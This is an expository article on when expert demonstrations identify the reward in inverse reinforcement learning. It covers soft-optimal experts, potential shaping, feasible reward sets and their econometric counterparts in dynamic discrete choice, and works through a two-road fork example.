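# When expert demonstrations identify the reward, and how restating the task changes what they reveal

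## What does it mean for demonstrations to reveal a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward that a decision-maker pursues from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward, which is a numerical score for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. This suits chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores minus 1, much better than cleaning a table, where hardly anyone can write down the right score but plenty of people can show how the job is done. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say the largest published application of IRL they know of is a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters. Its builders fitted it to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16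 to 24 per cent.

A demonstration records states and actions but no rewards. Two people may make the same choices for different reasons, in which case no amount of data about those choices can distinguish the reasons. The size of this ambiguity, and what would reduce it, depend on the task, the kind of expert and how the learner will use the reward.

### The task and the expert

A task here is a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by γ. The environment is everything in the task except the reward. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.

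The fork task is a small example that shows most of the difficulties. A traveller starts at S and takes either the left road to L or the right road to R. One step later, the traveller receives the reward for that goal and the episode ends. Suppose the reward is 2 at L, 1 at R and 0 on the roads, and γ is 0.9. After the episode ends, the traveller stays in an absorbing state where every reward is zero.

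The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the traveller can expect from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the total expected from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An optimal expert always takes an action with the highest Q, so the value of a state, V(s), is the largest Q(s, a). In the fork task, V(L) = 2 and V(R) = 1, so Q(S, left) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and Q(S, right) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The optimal expert therefore always goes left, because that action has the higher Q.

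People are rarely so consistent, and much of the theory uses a softer expert. A soft-optimal expert maximises reward plus λ times entropy, where the entropy of a policy in a state, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive what this expert does:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

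V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

Both sums run over the available actions b. The Bellman equation for Q is unchanged except that V now includes the entropy bonus. With λ = 1, the soft-optimal traveller takes the left road 71 per cent of the time. V(S) rises to 2.14, of which 1.54 is expected reward and 0.60 is entropy. L and R have only one available action each, so they add no entropy. As λ shrinks towards zero, the soft-optimal expert behaves more and more like the optimal one.

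### Two levels of identifiability

Suppose the learner has unlimited demonstrations. It can then count how often the expert took each action in each state, and as Cao and colleagues point out, those frequencies converge to the expert's policy. Counting also gives the transition probabilities, provided that every state-action pair keeps appearing. The remaining problem is to infer the reward from the policy, the environment, the discount factor and the type of expert.

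*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a question about inverting the map from rewards to behaviour, for a given environment and type of expert. The reward is identifiable if any two rewards that produce the same distribution of behaviour are equivalent in some stated sense. The definition allows for equivalent rewards because some changes to the reward don't affect any expert's behaviour. In a task that never ends, for example, adding 5 to every reward raises the value of every course of action by the same amount. The definition also needs each reward to produce exactly one distribution of behaviour. This holds for a soft-optimal expert, whose best policy is unique, but an optimal expert facing a tie could act in several ways.

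The choice of equivalence sets how much the learner is asking for. Kim and colleagues use two.

- **Trajectory level.** Two rewards count as equivalent if their discounted totals along all trajectories from the same starting state differ by one constant. A learner who identifies the reward to this level knows how much the expert prefers one whole course of events to another. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability.
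- **State-action level.** Two rewards count as equivalent only if the rewards of all individual state-action pairs differ by one constant. The learner then knows where along the way the reward arrives. This is strong identifiability.

The fork task shows the difference between them. We call the reward above the destination reward, since the traveller cares only about the goals. A different traveller might find both goals equally good, at 1 each, but enjoy the view from the left road and get 0.9 for taking it. We call this the scenery reward.

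| | Destination reward | Scenery reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the left road | 0 | 0.9 |
| Taking the right road | 0 | 0 |
| Payment at L | 2 | 1 |
| Payment at R | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted total, going left | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Discounted total, going right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the soft-optimal expert goes left | 71% | 71% |
| The same chance if the two roads swap destinations | 29% | 71% |

Because the totals agree, the two rewards are the same at the trajectory level, although they differ at the state-action level. Even unlimited demonstrations on the original roads would therefore not distinguish the two travellers. Behaviour mixes the reward an action brings now with the reward it leads to later, and Cao and colleagues regard separating the two as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

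The fork task fails at the state-action level because it has four unknown payments but only two routes, and two totals cannot determine four numbers. Kim and colleagues generalize this argument with a matrix that records how often each possible trajectory (row) passes through each state-action pair (column). With one starting state and no discounting, a learner who has identified the reward at the trajectory level can also identify it at the state-action level exactly when the matrix's columns are linearly independent. This requires a task with sufficiently varied trajectories.

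Demonstrations do not always reveal the reward, even at the trajectory level. Kim and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal expert reveals it at this level when transitions are deterministic and there is a single starting state, because the expert can then choose any feasible trajectory. Random transitions can prevent this. In their counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random next state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The expert cannot make reaching that state more likely, so it chooses all actions with equal probability, just as it would if every state had the same reward. Similarly, if a coin toss sent travellers at the fork to L or R whichever road they took, their choice of road would not reveal which goal they preferred.

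### Copying needs less, and prediction needs more

Whether it matters that demonstrations reveal the reward depends on how they will be used. Imitation learning means learning from demonstrations to act as well as the expert, with or without inferring a reward. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the demonstrations as states labelled with the expert's actions and fits a policy to them directly. It does not need to assume that the expert is optimal for any reward.

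*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when ambiguity about the reward does harm. It treats the data source as a function f from rewards to data, and the intended use as a function g from rewards to whatever the user wants to compute. The data are sufficient if any two rewards that give the same data under f also give the same result under g. When the goal is to copy a soft-optimal expert in the same environment, f and g both map a reward to the expert's policy, so the data are always sufficient. An imitator who wrongly infers the scenery reward still goes left 71 per cent of the time. Methods that imitate by first inferring a reward can also work without finding the true one. Rawat and Rust cite a 2004 result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that, when the reward is a weighted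 sum of known features such as distance or traffic, matching the expert's discounted feature totals is enough to imitate the expert, though it does not determine the weights.

Predicting behaviour is harder when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks make the left road lead to R and the right road lead to L. The destination traveller now goes left 29 per cent of the time, while the scenery traveller still goes left 71 per cent of the time. Here g is the policy under the new transitions, and the test fails because g differs between the two travellers. A cloned policy doesn't solve the problem, because it would keep choosing left at the old rate whatever the traveller wanted.

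Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued against forecasting the effects of a new government policy from relationships estimated under the old one. Those relationships consist of people's optimal decision rules, which shift when circumstances do, so a change of policy "will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", in the passage that Cao and colleagues quote. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that economists usually use "policy" to mean part of the environment, such as a tax, whereas in reinforcement learning it means the decision rule itself.) *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) restates the critique as a failure of identification, because the estimated coefficients blend the economy's own dynamics with the government's rule for responding to it. It also argues that Lucas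 overstated the case by treating the problem as insoluble in principle.

The usual remedy is to estimate what does not change with the policy, such as people's preferences. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so past data contain almost no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred consumers' preferences under the high tax, then computed how they would behave under other rates. Their model implied that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) lists the same kinds of target in IRL terms: the reward a decision-maker would collect under another policy, or after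 an intervention on the state dynamics or the available actions.

All of this assumes that the expert's tastes stay the same when the environment changes, which demonstrations from the old environment cannot test. Some predictions, however, don't require knowing which reward is correct. If someone adds 1 to the payment at L and leaves the roads alone, the destination reward and the scenery reward both give an 86 per cent chance of going left. The two travellers behaved differently earlier because the change altered where the roads lead. Rawat and Rust point to econometric work showing that important classes of predictions are robust in this way, so a learner can sometimes predict behaviour even when the reward is ambiguous.

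### From Kalman to econometrics

The question is older than machine learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which quadratic performance criteria would make a given control law for a linear system optimal. Economists studied related questions in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues cite Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa (1976), who studied how to infer preferences when actions have immediate outcomes, and Thomas Sargent (1978), who studied a dynamic case using data on labour demand.

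Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem to machine learning, citing both Sargent's article and studies of why horses change gait. Cao and colleagues credit the paper with observing that the problem is ill-posed, since even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour is consistent with many rewards. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms. They wanted to acquire skilled behaviour by imitating an expert and also, beyond imitation, to find out what reward a natural system optimises.

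Econometricians had meanwhile built nearly the same theory under the name of dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. The standard example from that work is the decision to replace a bus engine. In this model people always take the best action, but their reward for each option includes a shock that the analyst cannot see, so their choices look random from outside. For the traveller at the fork, the shock would be a fresh whim about each road on every trip.

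Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two models coincide if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale. The model with shocks then yields the same Q, policy and distribution of data as a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1. Identification results from one field can therefore be used in the other, but no record of states and actions could show which model is right. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone should value the entropy of their own behaviour, and prefer the account with hidden shocks.

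### Restating the task

If one task leaves the reward ambiguous, the natural next step is to restate the task. Restating can mean several operations, only some of which add new evidence.

Rewriting the reward adds no new information. Changing the destination reward into the scenery reward is an example of potential shaping, which rewrites the reward without changing the expert's choices. Potential shaping helps describe which rewards the learner cannot tell apart.

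Moving the reward to the end of the episode also leaves the data unchanged, but it narrows the candidate rewards. If the learner can assume that the roads carry no reward, the odds at the fork give the difference in reward between the goals. Here log(0.71/0.29) is about 0.9, and dividing by the discount factor gives 1, which is correct for the destination traveller. The same calculation gives 1 for the scenery traveller, whose true difference is 0. The extra information comes from the assumption rather than the data, so the answer is reliable only if the assumption holds.

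Adding a transition or an exit changes what the expert can do, so the learner needs new demonstrations. For example, a third road at S that leads home for a known payment would give the traveller something new to compare with L and R. Changing the dynamics also requires new demonstrations. If the roads swap destinations and the traveller still wants the same things, the old and new odds together determine the difference in reward between the two roads and between the two goals. They don't determine how much either goal is worth on its own, because every trip still takes one road and ends at one goal.

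## What does a perfectly optimal expert reveal in a single task?

The simplest case of IRL has one task, an expert who never makes a mistake, and a learner who knows the environment and the expert's whole policy. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a condition for a reward to fit such an expert. The condition is easiest to follow when the reward depends only on the state. The traveller at the fork then receives r(S) at the start, r(L) or r(R) at the goal, and nothing after the episode ends. The destination reward has this form, but the scenery reward does not, because it depends on the road taken.

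### Ng and Russell's condition

Let r be the list of rewards for all states, and V the list of the states' values under the expert's policy π. Let P_π be the matrix whose row for state s holds the probabilities of the next state when the expert acts in s, and let P_a be the same matrix for someone who takes action a in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) gives the derivation line by line.

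1. Under the expert's policy, the Bellman equation is V = r + γP_πV. Solving it gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1.
2. A policy is optimal exactly when the expert's action has at least as high a Q as any other action, in every state. The reward r(s) is the same for all actions in s, so it cancels. What remains is a comparison of next states: P_πV ≥ P_aV for every action a.
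3. Substituting the first line into the second gives the condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

The middle factor equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an expert who starts at s. Multiplying it by r gives the expert's value in each state. The first factor compares where the expert's action leads with where a leads. Each row of the product, multiplied by γ, is therefore the value the expert would lose by taking a once and then returning to π.

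Suppose the expert always goes left at the fork. Only S offers a choice, so P_π − P_right has a single non-zero row, with 1 in the column for L and −1 in the column for R. Since V(L) = r(L) and V(R) = r(R), the condition reduces to r(L) − r(R) ≥ 0.

We can infer only that the traveller values L at least as much as R. Rewards of 2 for L and 1 for R fit this, but so do 2 and 1.99, or 1000 and −1000. The choice tells us nothing about the reward at S, because every trip collects it. More demonstrations would not help, since the traveller would go left every time.

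### A cone with zero at its tip

Every inequality in the condition is linear in r. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number, or adding two feasible rewards, gives another feasible reward, so the feasible reward set is a cone. For the fork, it is the half of three-dimensional space on one side of the plane r(L) = r(R). *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) also puts a lower and an upper limit on each reward value, which makes the set a polytope, a solid with flat faces. For the fork, this polytope is half a cube.

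*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same geometry using the occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. With γ = 0.9, a trip to the left spends 10 per cent of its discounted time at S, 9 per cent at L and 81 per cent after the end. A trip to the right spends the 9 per cent at R instead. A policy's expected total is proportional to the sum of each share times its reward, so a reward acts as a direction, and the expert is optimal if no other policy lies further along it. The possible occupancy measures form their own polytope, and an expert who always acts the same way in each state sits at one of its corners. The same corner is the furthest point in many directions, so such an expert reveals little about the reward.

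If the reward may also depend on the action, the set is larger. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues (2021) with an explicit recipe for its members. In the notation used here, it is

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state. A(s, a) is the loss from taking action a, which is zero for the expert's own actions and can be any nonnegative number for the others. The destination reward and the scenery reward both have a loss of 0.9 for going right, but V(L) is 2 for the destination reward and 1 for the scenery reward. Trips that always go left don't determine either the loss or V.

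The tip of the cone is the zero reward. If no state gives any reward, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Every policy is also optimal if all states, including the absorbing one, give the same reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward but still allows an equal reward for every state-action pair, and they warn that a solver may return such a reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties.

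Amin and Singh show that no algorithm can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose an algorithm always recovered the true reward when that reward was zero. An agent with zero reward may do anything, including going left on every trip. The algorithm would then have to return zero whenever it saw only left trips, and it would be wrong about the destination traveller. They therefore don't require an algorithm to identify the true reward when it is constant.

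The zero reward is a problem even if the learner only has to copy the expert. A feasible reward makes the expert's policy optimal, but other policies may be optimal too. A learner that plans with the zero reward has no reason to go left.

Sometimes zero is nearly the only reward consistent with the expert's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues consider an expert who pursues one subgoal after another, such as a snake on a 48-by-48 grid whose food reappears at a random place each time the snake eats it. The snake's moves conflict if a single fixed reward has to explain them all, so the optimisation is likely to return zero. They avoid this by splitting the record of moves each time the food moves and inferring a separate reward for each stretch.

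### What ties would add

The condition uses "at least as much" because an expert with two equally good actions may always choose the same one. A traveller who is indifferent between L and R but chooses L out of habit produces the same record as one who strongly prefers L.

A learner who knew all the optimal actions in each state could distinguish these two travellers. If left is the only optimal road, then r(L) > r(R). This excludes every constant reward, including zero, but still allows a gap of 0.001 or 1000. If both roads are optimal, then r(L) = r(R), and the feasible set shrinks from half of the space to a plane. This is the only case in which a perfectly optimal traveller reveals the size of the gap. The reward at S remains unknown in both cases.

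If the expert takes both roads, the learner can infer a tie, because an optimal expert would never choose a worse action even once. This inference depends heavily on the expert being perfect, since a single wrong turn would make the learner conclude that the goals are worth exactly the same.

### What the expert never visits

Ng and Russell's condition requires knowing the expert's action in every state, but recorded trips show only the expert's actions in the states they reached. Suppose a traveller at R can either stop or walk on to a café, which gives reward r(C) one step later. Someone who always goes left never reaches R, so their trips don't show what they would do there.

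Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, compare two definitions of the feasible set. The older one requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, so the learner must know whether the traveller would stop at R. Their own definition requires only that the policy earn the highest possible total from the start. They prove that this is the same as requiring the expert's actions to be best in the states it visits, however it might behave elsewhere. At the fork, r(L) must then be at least r(R) and at least r(R) + 0.9 r(C). The café may be pleasant or unpleasant, as long as both conditions hold. The new set always contains the old one, and the two are equal when the expert visits every state.

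The expert's left trips also don't show where the right road leads. A learner with no other source for this cannot write down the inequality. Lazzati and colleagues therefore bound the feasible set with an inner set and an outer set. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every environment consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. With state rewards at the fork, the outer set excludes nothing, because the unseen right road might also lead to L.

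### Choosing one reward

Most algorithms have to return a single reward, so they add a rule for choosing one. Ng and Russell's rule favours rewards that clearly separate the expert's action from the alternatives. In the version Zhu and colleagues give, the learner sums the gap between the expert's action and the next best one over all states, then subtracts a sparsity penalty (a weight times the sum of the absolute rewards). It chooses the rewards that maximise the result, within a limit on the size of each reward.

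In the fork, the learner maximises r(L) − r(R) minus the penalty. With a limit of 1 and a sparsity weight between 0 and 1, the learned reward is 1 at L, −1 at R and 0 at S. Raising the limit to 100 changes the rewards at L and R to 100 and −100. With a weight above 1, the learned reward is zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a critical sparsity weight above which the zero reward is optimal, and they recommend a weight just below it. They treat the limit as a scale that the user can set freely.

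*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, uses a different margin. According to Parr's *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), the algorithm limits the length of the weight vector and chooses the feature weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest amount. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the margin is small. With one feature per state, and going right as the only rival policy, the weights at the fork are 0.71 and −0.71.

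A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and discards the rewards that don't fit the expert's behavior. If the prior for each state's reward is uniform between −1 and 1, the remaining rewards average 1/3 at L and −1/3 at R.

| Rule | Reward at S | Reward at L | Reward at R |
|---|---|---|---|
| True destination reward | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest gap, limits −1 and 1, small sparsity weight | 0 | 1 | −1 |
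| The same with limits 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same with a sparsity weight above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest margin, weight vector of length 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Average under a uniform prior | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

All five answers come from the same trips, so they differ because the rules differ. A given rule would return the same answer for any traveller who always goes left, whatever that traveller's true gap. Even the zero at S, which happens to be correct in this case, comes from the sparsity penalty, the limit on length or the symmetry of the prior.

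The rule for choosing a reward can also determine where along the route the reward arrives. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a weaker baseline policy, such as one that acts at random. If the reward may depend on the action, this rule puts the whole reward on taking the left road and none on reaching L, because a reward one step earlier is discounted less. The learner would then mistake the destination traveller for one who took the left road for its scenery.

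A rule can still work well when its assumptions suit the task. Zhu and colleagues tested the gap-and-sparsity rule on a 16-by-16 grid where moves went astray 10 per cent of the time. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same up to scale), and its optimal policy matched the expert's action in 94 per cent of states. The mismatches are probably ties, since the constraints keep the expert's action optimal everywhere. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in an inferior local optimum. Zhu and colleagues value the resulting reproducibility, particularly for neuroscience, though the effects of a badly chosen rule would be just as reproducible.

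The choice matters once the environment changes. Suppose roadworks add an unpaid step to the left road. The destination traveller still goes left, because 0.9 × 2 is more than 1. Someone with payments of 1 and 0.95 would switch to the right, although both travellers behaved identically before. Every answer in the table except the zero reward predicts that both will go left.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call picking any feasible reward and planning with it a best-case method, because it is only sure to work if the pick happens to be right. They prefer averaging, but show that a uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies over others. In the fork with the café, before any demonstrations, a prior that is uniform between −1 and 1 gives a 35 per cent chance that the best policy is to go right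 and walk on to the café. It gives only a 15 per cent chance to the policy that goes left and would walk on if it were ever at R.

Lazzati and Metelli instead propose a prior that makes every deterministic policy equally likely. In the states that the expert visited, the average feasible reward is then 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. In their grid simulations, planning with this reward mostly repeated the expert's actions, even after they reversed the direction in which each action moved the agent. This is sensible if the expert cares about the actions themselves, but not if the expert cares about where they lead. They also note that the prior may no longer treat policies equally in a new environment.

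### Estimating the whole set

If two algorithms can return different rewards that both fit the expert perfectly, researchers can't easily tell how close either is to the right answer. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli argue that this ambiguity slowed the theory of IRL for a long time. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating the whole feasible set and choosing a single reward later. The expert's policy and the environment completely determine this set, so researchers can measure how far an estimate is from it and how many samples they need for a given accuracy. Skalse and colleagues borrow a similar approach from econometricians such as Charles Manski, who describe the ambiguity that remains under stated assumptions instead of adding assumptions until only one answer is left.

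The set also shows which predictions are safe. If the two roads swap destinations, every state reward in the set makes going right at least as good as going left. After the roadworks, the better road depends on which reward is true, but the set still limits the possible losses. With reward values between −1 and 1, going left could lose the traveller at most 0.09 in discounted reward compared with the better road, while going right could lose up to 1.71. A cautious learner would go left without deciding which reward is true. Lazzati and Metelli object that such worst-case planning can be too conservative, is generally hard to compute, and depends on the limits placed on the rewards.

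Estimating the set is also difficult in large tasks. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove that without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn the set efficiently when the number of states is very large, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They replace the yes-or-no test of membership with a score that measures how far the expert's total falls short of the best possible total under a candidate reward. If the expert goes left, a candidate reward of 1 at L and 1.5 at R gives a shortfall of 0.45. The zero reward gives no shortfall, so it still counts as a perfect fit.

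## Why does an expert who sometimes takes worse actions reveal more?

An optimal traveller who prefers L goes left on every trip, whether L is worth slightly more than R or a thousand times more. A soft-optimal traveller sometimes goes right, but less often when the difference in value is larger, so how often they go right reveals how much more L is worth than R.

### From frequencies to values

Suppose the expert is in state s and knows Q(s, a) for every action. The expert picks a probability m(a) for each action to maximise expected value plus λ times entropy:

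Σ m(a) Q(s, a) − λ Σ m(a) log m(a)

Kang solves this problem for λ = 1, and the same steps work for any positive λ.

1. At the best m, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. The derivative with respect to m(a), which is Q(s, a) − λ log m(a) − λ, must therefore be the same for every action.
2. So Q(s, a) − λ log m(a) equals some number c that does not depend on the action, and m(a) = exp((Q(s, a) − c)/λ).
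3. The probabilities sum to 1, which gives c = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ).
4. Putting this m back into the objective gives Σ m(a) c = c. The number c is therefore the value V(s).

Step 2 then becomes the identity on which the rest of the theory depends:

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the same for all actions in a state, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The difference in Q between two actions is λ times the log of the ratio of their probabilities.

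If a traveller with λ = 1 goes left at the fork 75 per cent of the time, the odds of going left are 3 to 1, so Q(S, left) − Q(S, right) = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. If only the goals give reward, dividing this by the discount factor of 0.9 gives a difference of 1.22 between the rewards at L and R. An optimal traveller who went left would reveal only that the reward at L is at least as large as the reward at R.

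A soft-optimal expert also visits more of the environment. The expert takes every action with positive probability, so over enough trips they reach every state reachable from the start. In the version of the fork with a café beyond R, a traveller who goes right on a quarter of trips also shows whether they would stop at R or walk on to the café.

A constant reward also no longer fits all behaviour. Under a constant reward, a soft-optimal expert with the same number of actions in every state would choose each action equally often, so a 75 per cent preference for the left road at the fork rules out a constant reward. Kim and colleagues complain that researchers often cite the constant reward as proof that IRL is hopeless in general.

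### One reward for every value function

The identity gives differences in Q, but the learner wants r. Q combines the reward an action brings now with the value of the states it leads to, and Cao and colleagues prove exactly how much this leaves open. Fix λ, a discount factor below 1, and a policy that gives every action a positive probability. Their Theorem 1 is that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces this policy with v as its value function:

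r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

At most one such reward exists, because the formula is the identity with Q written out using the Bellman equation. We still need to check that this reward has v as its value.

Substituting v into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives the action value r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), which by construction equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The soft maximum of these action values is v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s). The last term is zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so v solves the equation.

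The function v is the only solution. Let d be the largest difference between two solutions across all states. Their action values differ by at most γd, and a soft maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so the two solutions also differ by at most γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero. Cao and colleagues prove the same result by applying Jensen's inequality to the states where the difference is largest and smallest. With v as the value, the identity returns the original policy.

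The learner can therefore choose any v and get a reward that fits perfectly. Here are four choices of v for the traveller who goes left 75 per cent of the time, with the value after the episode ends fixed at zero.

| | Log-policy reward | Only the goals pay | A pleasant left road | A terrible right road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen v at S, L, R | 0, 0, 0 | 2.29, 2.22, 1 | 2.29, 1, 1 | 0.29, 0, 5 |
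| Taking the left road | −0.29 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Taking the right road | −1.39 | 0 | 0 | −5.60 |
| Payment at L | 0 | 2.22 | 1 | 0 |
| Payment at R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of going left | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last traveller values R far more than L but usually avoids it because the road there is so unpleasant. So the learner can't even tell which goal a traveller prefers unless it knows something about the roads.

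For a perfectly optimal expert, the recipe for feasible rewards had two free parts: a value function and a non-negative loss for each action the expert avoids. In the soft-optimal formula, −λ log π(a | s) replaces the loss, and the data determine it, so only the value function is still free. Reinforcement learning researchers call this freedom potential shaping.

Cao and colleagues confirm by counting how many numbers remain free. With n states and k actions in each, the reward has nk unknown numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent observations, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n free numbers, one for each state's value. One of these degrees of freedom is harmless, since adding the same amount to every value adds a constant to the reward. The fork has four unknown rewards and one independent observation, which leaves three free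 numbers, the values at S, L and R.

More actions increase the known share of the reward, but n numbers remain free. In a 2021 simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues had 50 unknown rewards and 40 independent observations. They gave an optimiser the exact policy and transitions, so there was no sampling error. The fitted reward reproduced the policy with errors on the order of 0.0001 but differed from the true reward.

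The simplest member of the family sets v to zero everywhere, so the reward is λ log π(a | s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* starts from this reward because a learner can compute it from choice frequencies without planning. Under this reward, every state is equally good to the expert, who values an action only for its immediate reward. This is enough to copy the expert's behaviour, but if the roads swapped destinations, a traveller with this reward would still go left 75 per cent of the time, while one who cares only about the goals would go left 25 per cent of the time.

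*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the theorem's formula for episodes with a fixed number of steps. The reward and v may both change from step to step in this setting, so there are n free numbers for every step. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows any v whose square has a finite average over the states the expert visits, then uses least squares to pick one reward from the family.

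### The same result in econometrics

Econometricians had found this ambiguity long before, in an equivalent model with hidden shocks. In 1993, V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used the log ratio of choice probabilities to recover differences in Q. In 1994, Rust showed that choices alone do not identify the reward. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much of the reward remains unidentified. In Kang's restatement, two rewards give the same choices exactly when their difference has the form Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) for some function Φ of the state. This is Theorem 1, with Φ as the difference between two choices of v.

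For example, in Rust's bus-engine model, a manager either keeps or replaces the engine at each mileage. The data give one number for each mileage, the odds of replacement, but there are two unknown rewards, one for keeping the engine and one for replacing it.

The econometricians' usual remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every state, which supplies the n missing numbers. Kang calls this the anchor action and uses replacement as the example, since the analyst can treat the cost of a new engine as known. If the anchor's reward is zero, the identity becomes

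V(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, anchor) V(s′) − λ log π(anchor | s)

This is one linear equation per state, with a unique solution for V. Theorem 1 then gives every other reward.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences over state-action pairs the model can represent. That holds for the observed behaviour, but an anchor value chosen without evidence can still lead to wrong predictions. At the fork, L and R have only one action each, so setting the anchors to zero means setting both goals to zero. The learner would then attribute the whole preference to the left road and wrongly predict that swapping the destinations changes nothing.

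These results mostly assume a finite list of actions, and often a finite list of states, but a robot arm has a continuum of both. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the result to very general state and action spaces when episodes have a fixed length. Probabilities of single actions become densities, and there is a new ambiguity because changing the reward on a set of points that the expert reaches with probability zero doesn't affect the demonstrations. They prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus a change of this kind. The sets reached with probability zero are the same for all soft-optimal experts in the same environment, so they don't depend on the reward the learner is trying to find.

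### The trajectory formula and random outcomes

Another popular model, the maximum entropy IRL that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assigns probabilities to whole trajectories instead of single choices. A trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. When transitions are deterministic, a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 and no discounting behaves this way. Each choice has log probability r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), and summing these along a trajectory cancels every value except the first, leaving the total reward minus V at the start.

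In a random environment the cancellation fails, because the expert's choice depends on the average of V(s′) over possible next states rather than on its value at the state that actually comes next. Kim and colleagues call it a common misconception that multiplying the formula by the transition probabilities gives the soft-optimal expert's trajectories.

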